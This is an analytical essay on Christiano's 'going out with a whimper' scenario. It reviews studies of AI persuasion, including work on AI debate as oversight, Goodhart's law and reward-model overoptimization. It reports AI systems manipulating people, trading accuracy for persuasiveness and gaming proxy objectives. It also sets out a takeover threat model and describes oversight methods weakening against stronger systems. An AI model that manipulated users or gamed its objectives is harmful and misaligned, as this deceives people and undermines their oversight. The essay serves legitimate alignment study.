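# Manipulation and the loss of human reasoning in the "going out with a whimper" scenario

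## The slow-failure story and the question it raises

The "going out with a whimper" scenario is a hypothetical account of how humanity could gradually lose control of its future to artificial intelligence, without a war, a coup or any single event that people could point to afterwards. It is the first of two parts of *What failure looks like*, a blog post that Paul Christiano, then an AI alignment researcher at OpenAI, published on the forum LessWrong in March 2019. Christiano thought failure would probably look different from what he called the stereotyped image of AI catastrophe, in which a powerful and malicious system takes its creators by surprise and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else.

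The post is short and abstract. Rohin Shah, who nominated it for LessWrong's review of the year's posts, conceded in the comments that it was light on concrete details, though he still found the stories compelling. Because the post is so compressed, readers have come away with two different ideas of what drives Part I, and the wording supports both. Some think it is about persuasion, with machines becoming so good at shaping what people believe that people can no longer think their way out. Others think it is about bad targets, with persuasion as one unpleasant by-product.

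### The whimper and the bang

Both parts start from how developers build systems with machine learning. Developers choose a score, and a training process adjusts the system step by step towards whatever scores well, so nobody writes the finished program by hand.

In Part I, the problem is that the score measures only something close to what people care about. Part II ("going out with a bang") concerns systems whose aims differ from the score. Christiano points to organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth as patterns that tend to expand their own influence. If training happens to produce such a pattern inside a capable system, the score will not reveal it, because scoring well is a good way to gain influence. The system makes itself useful and looks harmless. Then, during some period of strain such as a war or a serious cyberattack, people could no longer recover from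 many automated systems failing together, and the system no longer benefits from behaving well. Christiano expects obvious destruction and no opportunity to correct course afterwards.

The whimper has no such moment, but he does not keep the two scenarios strictly apart. An automated corporation that one day takes the money and runs could belong to either, and he thinks the world of Part I could quickly become much worse if influence-seeking systems have become entrenched in it.

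### What the story assumes

Christiano presents both parts as the most important problems "if we fail to solve intent alignment". He had defined the term a year earlier in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), where an AI system A is aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". The definition concerns only motive, so an assistant who buys apples because it believes H likes them is aligned even if H would have preferred oranges. An assistant can also be aligned while knowing too little about the world or making moral mistakes. Christiano admitted that the definition was imprecise, partly because it is unclear what "trying" means for a machine. A system's aim is not necessarily its training objective, just as people do not necessarily aim at reproductive fitness because evolution selected them for it.

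*Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020) reconstructs the state of technology that Part I depends on. Engineers can deploy powerful systems that pursue easy-to-measure objectives but cannot yet build systems that pursue hard-to-measure ones. Clarke also states a premise that Christiano left implicit, that AI is by then "responsible for" a very large fraction of the economy. Without this premise the story is much weaker, because badly chosen targets at the margins of an economy are an old and survivable problem. Christiano had in mind a world with reasonably broad deployment of AI. He expected that with much faster progress the same problems would occur inside a single laboratory, in a form closer to the stereotype of an AI catastrophe.

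Replying to comments, Christiano wrote that in his median outcome, people solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. In his median failure, they solve enough of it to prevent the most overt disasters, such as systems that kill people or tamper with sensors. The whimper is roughly the kind of failure that remains. In an interview for the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2021), Christiano guessed that failure to align AI makes the future 10 or 20 percent worse in expectation, a figure that already includes the chance that nothing goes wrong.

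Clarke worried in a footnote, without elaborating, that the whimper could happen even with a satisfactory solution to intent alignment. The worry is reasonable, because a system that sincerely tries to do what a police chief wants will push down the reported crime rate if the chief wants a low figure.

### Part I, step by step

The story begins with a difference that already exists between goals that can be measured quickly and easily and goals that cannot. In Christiano's examples, persuading someone is easier to measure than helping them find out what is true, and reducing a feeling of uncertainty is easier to measure than adding knowledge. Reported life satisfaction is likewise easier to measure than a good life, reported crime than crime prevented, and wealth on paper than effective control over resources. One can pursue the easily measured goal in each pair by trying many strategies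 and keeping whatever scores well, without understanding why it does. The other goal requires understanding. Christiano gives the example of a voter, Bob. One can find a way to win him over by trial and error, but helping him decide requires understanding.

On this account, machine learning widens the gap because it lets people try vastly more strategies and search far larger spaces of possible actions. A commenter, Tobias Baumann, objected that organizations already pursue goals that are easy to measure, and that a general intelligence should also be able to optimize for goals that are hard to measure. Christiano agreed that AI need not have this bias. He was describing what he thought most likely to go wrong with techniques of the form "try a bunch of things and do more of what works".

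Christiano writes that people thinking and talking about the future they want are now a powerful force in shaping it. In his scenario, human reasoning weakens over time compared with "new forms of reasoning honed by trial-and-error", and eventually optimization for measurable goals determines society's direction. This can happen even if people don't get any worse at thinking.

People try to harness the new power by constructing proxies, which are measurable quantities that someone pursues in place of the goal people care about. A company, for example, pursues profit in place of value to its customers. The proxy and the goal mostly rise together at first, but under enough optimization the proxy keeps rising and the goal does not. In each of Christiano's examples, which include corporations, investors, police and legislators, high scores on the proxy eventually depend on deceiving or manipulating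 somebody.

Repairs work for a while, as people notice that a proxy has gone wrong, improve it, and put ad hoc restrictions on manipulation and abuse. But as the system grows more complicated, devising the repairs becomes too hard for human reasoning and requires its own trial and error. The repair process then has a measurable objective too, perhaps over a longer period. Eventually, large-scale attempts at reform meet opposition from "the collective optimization of millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals". Much of the scenario's plausibility depends on this breakdown of repair, which Christiano describes in three sentences.

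The decline is hard to see from the inside. Many people have a vague sense that something is wrong, and there may be populist pushes for reform, but these are poorly aimed. A state that really slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Intellectual elites disagree in good faith, because people are getting richer for a time, and because the forces taking control away from them look much like corporate lobbying or like any agent whose interests differ from his employer's. The story ends with civilization spreading through the stars and current human values as one force among many, and not a particularly strong one.

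Christiano later said that this closing image was the most misleading part of a misleading passage. Carl Shulman had complained in the comments that the post obscured the end state, in which AI systems control the means of coercive force. Christiano agreed that there had been a miscommunication. He explained that Part I covers the last period in which people could still have done something, and that this period might seem brief to an onlooker, with an outright takeover following perhaps on the order of a year later. Shulman doubted that the in-between world would last at all. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo most of the damage, while people who had lost the power to reverse things would go on to lose nearly everything.

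### The outcome to be explained

Part I has to explain how people could permanently lose the ability to steer society. They could be alive, richer than they are now, and still able to vote and own shares, while their long-term wishes make little difference to what happens. In the interview with Filan, Christiano compares his default picture to the situation of a person who is very rich on paper but whose instructions to subordinates never lead to anything. This person cannot find out what is actually happening or whom to hold accountable.

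The loss has to be permanent, because people have chased bad metrics before and recovered. Clarke reasons that, since AI systems do not directly kill everyone in Part I, it is an existential catastrophe in itself only if the bad state locks in, meaning that people can no longer reverse it even when they want to. Clarke leaves open how bad such a state would be. Humans might slowly go extinct as insects do today, or live without freedom or understanding in addictive virtual worlds. Clarke guesses that Christiano had in mind something milder, a world better than the present one in which humans can use only a sliver, say 1 percent, of the resources that a spacefaring civilization could reach, but does not see why that version should be the most likely. In all of these worlds, humans have lost the ability to steer the future.

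Later writers have kept the outcome but changed some of the mechanisms. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that even incremental improvements in AI can undermine human influence over the economy, culture and nation-states. In its account, AI replaces human labour and cognition in these domains, which weakens people's means of control, including voting and consumer choice, even if no one lies.

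### Manipulation as cause or as symptom

In Christiano's one-sentence summary of Part I, human reasoning "gradually stops being able to compete with sophisticated, systematized manipulation and deception", which keeps improving by trial and error; human control over the levers of power becomes less and less effective; and people ultimately lose any real ability to influence society's trajectory. Manipulation means changing what people believe or choose by exploiting or bypassing their reasoning instead of informing it. It comes first in the sentence, which suggests that it causes the rest, but Christiano joins the clauses only with semicolons and doesn't state a causal link.

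In the body of the story, human reasoning first loses out to any reasoning improved by trial and error, whatever measurable goal it serves, and manipulation appears later as one of the things that proxies reward. The summary instead presents manipulation itself as the competitor to human reasoning.

So the story can be read in two ways. On the discourse reading, corrupted communication causes the loss of control, because people can no longer find out what is going on or reach a shared view of it through argument, and so cannot repair anything. On the proxy reading, people gradually lose control because resources and decisions go to whatever scores well, and manipulation is a symptom, one of several ways to score well.

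The examples give some support to the discourse reading. Two of Christiano's five pairs of goals, the ones about persuasion and uncertainty, directly concern what people believe, and his legislators end up undermining people's ability to perceive problems, which repair depends on. The proxy reading has support from the order of exposition, the heading of Part I ("You get what you measure"), and the passage on states that put on the brakes, which may see the danger perfectly well but fall behind anyway.

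Readers have split along the same line. Clarke summarizes Part I in five points without mentioning manipulation, and brings it in only later, among the ways AI systems might oppose people who try to take influence back. *Critiquing “What failure looks like”* (2019) also omits manipulation from its summary, which describes machines optimizing easy-to-measure goals well past the point where those goals tracked what people wanted. Wei Dai, however, suggested in a comment under the post that "AI-powered memetic warfare makes all humans effectively insane" was an extreme case of Part I. Christiano had put memetic warfare (the use of engineered ideas as weapons) among "different problems not related to intent alignment per se". In the interview with Filan, he similarly treated AI's effect on how people talk to each other and think about what they want as a risk separate from alignment, though closely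 analogous.

Christiano's own sorting therefore leans towards the proxy reading, but it does not settle the matter. He set aside the wholesale corruption of human minds and kept the everyday manipulation of consumers, investors and citizens in Part I. His example of the rich person also fits either reading, since the subordinates may be lying or their affairs may have become too complicated for the employer to follow.

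The answer determines what people should protect. Keeping public argument and information honest might be enough to stop the slide if corrupted discourse is causing it, but if corrupted discourse is a symptom, honesty would let people see the slide without giving them the means to stop it.

One way to separate the readings is to keep the rest of Part I fixed but assume that optimization does not distort what people tell each other or learn about the world. (A weaker version of this assumption covers only honest talk, while a stronger one also covers honest measures and advice.) If people would still lose the ability to steer, then the outcome does not require manipulation, although manipulation could hasten it. If they would keep that ability, then manipulation is a necessary part of the cause. The answer may differ from step to step. For example, people with clear information might keep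 repairing their proxies for much longer but still lose out to rivals who do not repair theirs.

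## Why trial and error favours persuading over informing

Both readings of the whimper scenario depend on the claim that trial and error improves the pursuit of some goals faster than others. If it improved them all at the same rate, machines would help people understand their situation as fast as they helped anyone mislead them, and the process described in Part I would never start. Researchers have since run an experiment similar to Christiano's example of the voter Bob.

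### Bob's vote

*What failure looks like* gives two ways to get Bob to vote for a candidate called Alice. One is trial and error, and the other is to build a model that predicts Bob's behaviour and search for actions that lead him to vote for her. Either way, the persuader only needs a result that arrives soon. Bob's ballot is secret, but a campaign can ask him at the end of a phone call how he means to vote. By calling thousands of voters, it can drop the weaker messages within days, without knowing why the others work better.

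Helping Bob decide means working out whether voting for Alice would ultimately help create the kind of society he wants, which nobody can check within days. If Alice wins, her effects may take years to appear, by which time Bob may want something else, and nobody will see the society her opponent would have produced. In Christiano's account, a helper still has to learn from experience, but must understand how to interpret it, because there is no score for ranking one piece of advice above another.

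The example combines two difficulties, delay and the lack of a way to measure success. A doctor who wants to know whether a drug prevents heart attacks over ten years faces mainly delay, since she can count the heart attacks at the end. Someone who wants to know whether Bob voted well by his own standards would not know what to measure even after ten years.

### The easy and the hard goals

The hard goals in Christiano's five pairs are hard in different ways. The first pair, which he credits to Wei Dai, contrasts persuading someone with helping them find out what is true. Anyone can measure persuasion by asking the person the same question before and after a conversation. Measuring help with the truth requires knowing the truth from some other source, and often nobody does.

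An examiner can test whether my knowledge has grown, but this takes more work than asking how sure I feel, and the test covers only questions the examiner can already answer. Effective control over resources is similarly hard to measure. I can check whether I control my money by trying to use it, but I will rarely try this with all of it.

Actual crime prevention is harder to measure than reported crime because a crime that never happened leaves no record. Researchers can still compare districts, or ask people about crimes they did not report. A survey can measure life satisfaction in a minute, but whether someone is living a good life is the hardest to measure, because people disagree about what a good life is and may change their minds about their own.

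An evaluator with enough money could therefore narrow the gap in several of the pairs, which suggests that the gap depends partly on what people are willing to pay for. Christiano's argument still holds, because trial and error needs a great many scores and will tend to use cheap ones.

### Ngo's objection

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, disputed the argument in a written exchange with Christiano in 2021. He said that the story seems to need systems with a detailed understanding of the world, and that such systems would understand what they were doing and would not need trial and error. Developers would still have to train them by trial and error, but mostly on tasks with quick feedback. The systems would learn to reason well on those tasks, then apply that skill to tasks whose results take years. Similarly, people given tasks and spoken feedback in an unfamiliar field soon learn its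 subtler concepts and can aim at those as well as at whatever is easy to count. On this view, a system clever enough to manipulate Bob should also be able to learn to advise him.

Christiano agreed that the system understands what it is doing, but replied that humans are the ones using trial and error, because developers pick systems by their results without understanding how the systems work. They can find systems that achieve some goals this way, but he saw no plausible way to do so for others. He added that a system might generalize from tasks of 100 days to tasks of 10,000 days and still pursue the kind of goal that earned high scores over 100 days. He called it "completely unclear" that generalizing to longer horizons implies generalizing "from the measurable to the unmeasurable".

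Ngo then argued that long tasks differ so much from short ones that no task-specific aim, such as reducing reports of crime, would carry over. He expected a general motive to follow instructions to carry over instead, one with no strong bias towards measurable goals. Christiano thought a very natural version of following instructions was doing whatever the instruction-giver would rate highly, which raises the problem of systems trained on approval. He added that people could not test which motive a system had learned, because bad motives would also produce behaviour that looks good over long periods.

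The part of Ngo's case that holds up best, to my reader's eye and probably to most, concerns the cost of checking.

He argued that feedback for training has to take few resources to collect, but that a decision to keep or withdraw a deployed system can rest on evidence that takes far more. He imagined whole academic disciplines studying the effects of the most powerful systems, and thought those systems would have had no practice at gaming that kind of evidence. Christiano expected developers to train systems to do well on the more resource-intensive evidence too, and thought 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans would be a realistic training set. In Christiano's view, the two kinds of evidence differ only in degree, whereas people can't even cleanly define what they really want.

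By the end, Ngo was much more sympathetic to the argument. Christiano admitted that his post had glossed over how systems generalize. He put the chance that they generalize well, if people really try, at no less than 25 or 50 percent and no more than 50 or 75 percent.

Ngo's proposal deals fairly well with delay. It does less about the lack of a way to measure whether advice is good, because it relies on good advice coming along with general competence, and in Bob's case nobody could confirm from results that this had happened.

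### Training a model to persuade

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, came close to running the Bob experiment. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom each talked with one of 19 language models about a political issue. The researchers told the model which side to argue. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their final opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes, and the average condition moved opinion by 9.4 percentage points.

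They also trained models to persuade. They used 56,283 conversations whose effect they had already measured to teach a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o to predict, from an unfinished conversation, how far the person's opinion would move. At each turn the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the predictor picked the most promising one. This is almost exactly Christiano's method of combining a predictive model of the listener with a search over things to say. It made Meta's open Llama models 2.32 points more persuasive. The smallest Llama model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, which matched or exceeded that of a much larger version of GPT-4o. Models that their developers had already trained extensively gained only about 0.63 points.

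Personal information about the listener added less than half a point, so the predictor mainly modelled people in general. Bob's campaign may therefore need little information about him.

The researchers then used another model with web search to check 466,769 claims. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall it rated 81 percent of the claims as accurate, but accuracy tended to fall where persuasiveness rose:

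- Picking replies with the predictor lowered the share of accurate claims in the Llama models by 2.22 points.
- An instruction to argue with facts and evidence was the most persuasive of eight strategies. Under it, 62 percent of the claims from the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, against 78 percent under other instructions.
- That version was 3.50 points more persuasive than the version of August 2024, and its share of accurate claims was 12.53 points lower. The two differed only in OpenAI's later training, whose methods outsiders cannot see.

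The false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was. The inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of making many claims when the score doesn't penalize false ones.

Selecting for persuasion therefore reduced accuracy, as Christiano's argument would suggest, but the search itself reduced it only slightly. The experiment also tests only half of his comparison, because nobody put the same effort into training a model to inform and then compared the rates of improvement.

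### Machines against expert persuaders

A year later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with skilled people. The four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The human persuaders included the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, four of them world champions. Most of these groups could win cash prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows shifts in political attitudes, in percentage points, relative to a chat about a non-political topic.

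| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Laypeople selected by tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for about eight hours of practice with a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them. Measured within each experiment, the AI's lead over the debaters shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1. The lead disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and as slowly as a debater. These limits cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12, which again suggests that the advantage came from the volume of information.

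In the last experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and talking to professional fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence.

Participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. Their feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Asking people whether they learned something is therefore a poor way to find out whether they did, which bears directly on Christiano's pair about uncertainty and knowledge.

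The effects fade, though. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026 the team went back to 2,782 participants from the three attitude experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

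That matters little to a campaign that talks to Bob in the week before the election. Steering a society for decades would take repeated contact, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect. Their participants were also paid volunteers who sat through a median of 14 minutes of text, which few voters would do unprompted.

### Conspiracy beliefs

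The same technique can also correct people. In 2024 experiments by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, conversations with a language model reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations, whereas corrections of such beliefs usually have modest effects. Their follow-up, *Just the Facts* (2026), tested which part of the conversations caused the reduction. In it, 2,193 American adults each described a conspiracy theory they believed and rated their confidence in it before and after the conversation.

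The standard treatment lowered belief from 80.5 to 69.6 on a 100-point scale. Instructing the model to inform people instead of persuading them lowered it about as much, by 11.6 points. Instructing it to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument lowered it by only 3.8. In a second experiment with a newer model, belief fell by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 after a chat about an unrelated subject. The design could not reliably detect differences between versions smaller than about 6 or 7 points, so informing may be somewhat better or worse than persuading.

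So informing can work, and researchers can measure it. But they measured it by how much people's beliefs shifted, which is also how a propagandist would measure success. The shift counted as a measure of informing only because the researchers had good reason to think the theories were false.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested AI conversations that argued either for or against conspiracy theories. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed. Arguing against the theory lowered belief by 12.1 points and arguing for it raised belief by 13.6, and the sizes of these effects did not differ significantly. When the model argued for the theory, participants said that it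 gave them more new information, rated its arguments as stronger, and gained more trust in AI than when it argued against the theory. A developer who trained a model on how informed people felt would therefore have rewarded the misleading version.

Two remedies showed promise. A follow-up conversation that corrected the false claims brought belief below where it had started. When the researchers told an ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its explicitly false claims supporting conspiracies fell from 22.8 percent to 5.9 percent, and the rise in belief shrank by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points. It debunked conspiracies about as well as before. Accuracy is therefore easy to add to the target when someone wants it there, though even the constrained model raised belief in theories that were overwhelmingly false.

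### Debate and deliberation

Debunking works as a test because someone already knows the answer. AI debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, is an attempt to remove that requirement. Two equally capable systems argue for opposing answers, and a less capable judge decides between them.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, gave language-model debaters a science-fiction story and a question about it with two possible answers. The judges could not read the story, but they saw three rounds of arguments, with quotations that a tool had checked against the text. Human judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent when they had only the question. Language-model judges reached 76 percent, compared with 48. When the judges instead heard from a single adviser, who argued for the right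 answer half the time and the wrong one the other half, human judges were right 78 percent of the time and language-model judges 54 percent.

Khan and colleagues then optimized for persuasion. The model drafted up to 16 arguments at a time, and another model, which had not seen the story either, selected the one most likely to persuade the judge. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, because the selection helped the debater with the correct answer more than its opponent, but more persuasive single advisers made them less accurate.

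This is the best evidence against applying Christiano's claim too broadly. Trial and error selected only for the judge's approval, yet it brought judges closer to the truth when an equally strong opponent argued the other side. But Bob, asking a chatbot about Alice, is usually in the position of the judge with one adviser, where the same search did harm.

In later studies, debate does not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters have no information hidden from the judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) removed the hidden text and asked people about scientific and technological developments unfamiliar to most of the public. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. A single adviser produced no improvement. Among AI judges,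 debate raised accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent for GPT-5.2, but accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, a drop just short of statistical significance.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites work by Engels and colleagues comparing four oversight methods. Debate did best, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger relative to its overseer.

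Cooperative procedures may work better than adversarial ones. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a procedure that breaks a complex disagreement into simpler points that a weak judge can check, and reports that it improved judge accuracy by an average of 12.9 percent. It compares the procedure to research on AI mediation of human discussions, including work by Tessler and colleagues in 2024. Mediation has a similar measurement problem, because counting how many members of a group endorse a joint statement doesn't show whether they agree because they understand each other better or because the wording hides what divides them.

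### What remains hard to score

In nearly all these experiments on informing, somebody knew the correct answer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) notes that debate research has mostly used questions with an established answer, and instead studies subjective questions where neither the judge nor the debaters have access to one. Much of what Bob needs to decide is subjective in this way. A model could be rewarded for correctly saying whether Alice voted for a bill, because that can be checked, but there is often no way to check whether the bill was a good idea.

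Even on factual matters, checking claims one by one misses how an adviser has selected and arranged them. The adviser could tell Bob only true things about Alice, all from her best year in office. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that an overseer may verify the right proposition and still adopt an interpretation that the debater chose strategically. Selective use of true claims may partly explain the 4.6-point rise under the accuracy instruction, although some of the model's claims were still false. Scoring omissions would require judging what Bob most needed to hear, which is close to the original problem.

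It is also hard to tell whether help with one question leaves a person better at the next. Carro and colleagues ran a modest test of this in which judges read a debate on one claim and then answered a question on a related one. Accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 percent. The paper describes this as a transfer of the benefit, but the reported p-value was 1.0, so the data are no evidence of transfer. A test of Bob's judgement at the next election would take years and would have to separate the effect of the advice from everything else that happened to him in between.

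Christiano defines good help by the society Bob would like to live in, but an adviser can change that preference as well as Bob's beliefs about Alice. If it does, Bob may report years later that he is glad he voted as he did, and we will not be able to tell from his report whether the advice served his aims or replaced them.

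## How optimization separates a measure from its goal

Unlike a campaign that only wants votes, institutions that want safety, health or learning can't directly count what they want, so they have to pursue a proxy. Part I of Christiano's story depends on such proxies failing under heavy optimization.

The economist Charles Goodhart described this effect in 1975. In the early 1970s several central banks tried to control inflation by targeting quantities that had a stable relationship to it, but in most cases the relationship broke down once the quantity became a target (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020, *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*). Goodhart concluded that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". People now usually quote Goodhart's law in a later paraphrase by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure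 becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

The paraphrase is too sweeping, since many targets do some good for years. Judging the whimper scenario requires knowing what makes a proxy fail and whether anyone must be deceived for it to fail.

### Four mechanisms

In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant separated four mechanisms that people had lumped together under Goodhart's law.

Regressional Goodhart comes from imperfect correlation. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but the best few players among the very tall are unlikely to be the tallest of all, as Manheim (2020) points out in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*. Whoever picks the highest score selects partly for the goal and partly for the error in the measure. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the size of the effect for a simple case. Suppose the proxy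 equals the true value X plus an independent error Z, and both follow a normal distribution with an average of zero. Then an option with a proxy score of s has an expected true value of

s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)),

where Var stands for variance, a measure of spread. If X and Z have the same variance, an option that scores 10 is worth 5 on average. This is disappointing, but a higher score still means a better option, however far the search goes. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, treats this as the easiest form to beat, because a careful statistician can discount the score in advance.

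Extremal Goodhart happens when the relationship between a measure and its goal holds in the ordinary range but fails outside it. Among ordinary answers from a language model, longer ones may usually be better, so a scorer trained on them learns to give longer answers higher scores. A system optimized against that scorer then writes very long answers where people would prefer a short one. Gao and colleagues had seen this in other experiments. This form is harder to anticipate than the regressional one because nothing in the ordinary range shows that the relationship will fail.

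In causal Goodhart, the measure is correlated with the goal, but raising the measure doesn't raise the goal. In Manheim's example, a teacher notices that students who ask questions learn more, and so starts grading students on how many questions they ask. The students then ask more questions, and the extra questions get in the way of learning.

In adversarial Goodhart, somebody games the measure for their own ends. After the United States began judging teachers mainly by test scores, teachers and principals in several states altered the scores.

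Only the adversarial form requires anyone to work against the measure's purpose. The examples of the tall basketball player, the long-winded language model and the student with too many questions involve no deception.

### Paying for the part that shows

In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of how this works among people. In it, a worker has several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them.

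For example, a teacher may have to prepare pupils for a test and also encourage their curiosity. An hour of either takes the same effort, and she is content to work 40 hours a week without a bonus. On a fixed salary she has no reason to prefer either task, so she divides the 40 hours as the school asks. If the school adds a bonus for test scores, every hour she spends on curiosity loses her the bonus she could have earned in that hour, so even a small bonus leads her to move all her hours to the test. She may also work longer, perhaps 45 hours, but all 45 go to the test. If pupils need both things, the school does worse than it did with the fixed salary, so it does best to offer no bonus.

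In this model, nobody lies, and the test scores can be perfectly accurate. Even if the school knows exactly what its teacher is doing, it gets less of what it wanted because it has no way to pay for what the scores don't measure.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI system's reward function to a contract that doesn't specify what to do in every situation. Contracts between people are usually incomplete too, but people also rely on a supporting structure outside the contract, which helps explain why real teachers don't abandon curiosity altogether when they are offered a bonus. The paper proposes research on AI that could also draw on such a structure. Clarke says that institutions have checks and balances and some common sense to fall back on, but he doubts that AI systems pursuing easily measured goals will have them.

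Competition weakens such restraints among people as well. In Braganza (2019), *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, simulated agents compete on a proxy, and some of those who score badly drop out and are replaced by successors who adopt the winners' practices. Each agent also has some desire to serve the real goal. The system settles at a level of "corruption", by which Braganza means orientation towards the proxy, not necessarily dishonesty. That level depends on how much information the proxy holds about the goal and how strongly the agents want to serve the goal. The simulation therefore gives some support to both sides, since competition shifts practice towards the proxy, but the shift can stop well short of total neglect of the goal.

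### Leaving things out of the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a more drastic result about a machine. They illustrate it with a recommender system whose designers value the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four quantities can add up to no more than 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the objective, because diversity is costly to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure.

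The table follows one possible path under that constraint, from a starting point rich in the two things that the objective leaves out.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Objective | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system benefits its designers, because revenue and engagement were scarce and gaining more of them matters more than losing a little diversity. Partway through, it reaches the best available mix of the three. Nothing in the objective identifies that point, so the system keeps optimizing and leaves its designers worse off than when it started.

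The general model has any number of attributes that people value, and more of each is always better. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute uses resources and lowering one frees them. The objective includes only some of the attributes, and the system keeps improving its objective for as long as it can. If the process settles, every attribute outside the objective ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective, so the process would not have settled.

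According to the main theorem, total value eventually falls without limit if two conditions hold. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. The result holds whichever attributes the designers include and whatever algorithm the system uses. The first condition is met, for example, when each further unit of an attribute adds less and less value for the resources it takes.

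The "arbitrarily bad" conclusion depends on being able to reduce an omitted attribute almost without limit and still gain something by doing so. In the table the damage stops at 14.1, because reducing diversity below zero would not free any more attention. A real institution that ignores one valued thing may also do only limited harm. The model also assumes that nobody ever changes the objective, whereas the proxies in Christiano's story do change.

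The people in the model have no beliefs that the system could distort, and the objective always measures revenue and engagement correctly. The whole loss comes from the system moving resources away from what the objective omits. An incomplete objective and enough optimization are therefore sufficient to cause harm without any deception.

### Over-optimized reward models

Gao and colleagues measured the effect in language models in 2022, using systems of the GPT-3 generation. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second model that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Collecting enough human judgements to see where this goes wrong would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of people. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million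 and 3 billion parameters, to imitate its judgements and serve as the proxy.

They then optimized against the small models and watched what the large one made of the results. One method was best-of-n sampling, the same draft-and-select search as in the persuasion experiments, with n drafts at a time. The other was reinforcement learning, which changes the system itself. With both methods the true score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score mostly went on rising. For best-of-n the true score followed

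R = d(α − βd),

where d stands for how far the system's answers have moved from where they started, and α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. The score therefore peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance all the gains have gone. The researchers settled on this formula from data with n up to 1,000 and then checked it with n up to 60,000, where it still held.

Several of their other findings bear on when a proxy fails:

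- Larger reward models, and reward models trained on more comparisons, gave better true scores and lost less to over-optimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, a reward model hardly did better than chance.
- A penalty on straying far from the original system worked only like stopping earlier. The researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings.
- A larger language model did not over-optimize more than a smaller one, though they compared only two sizes.

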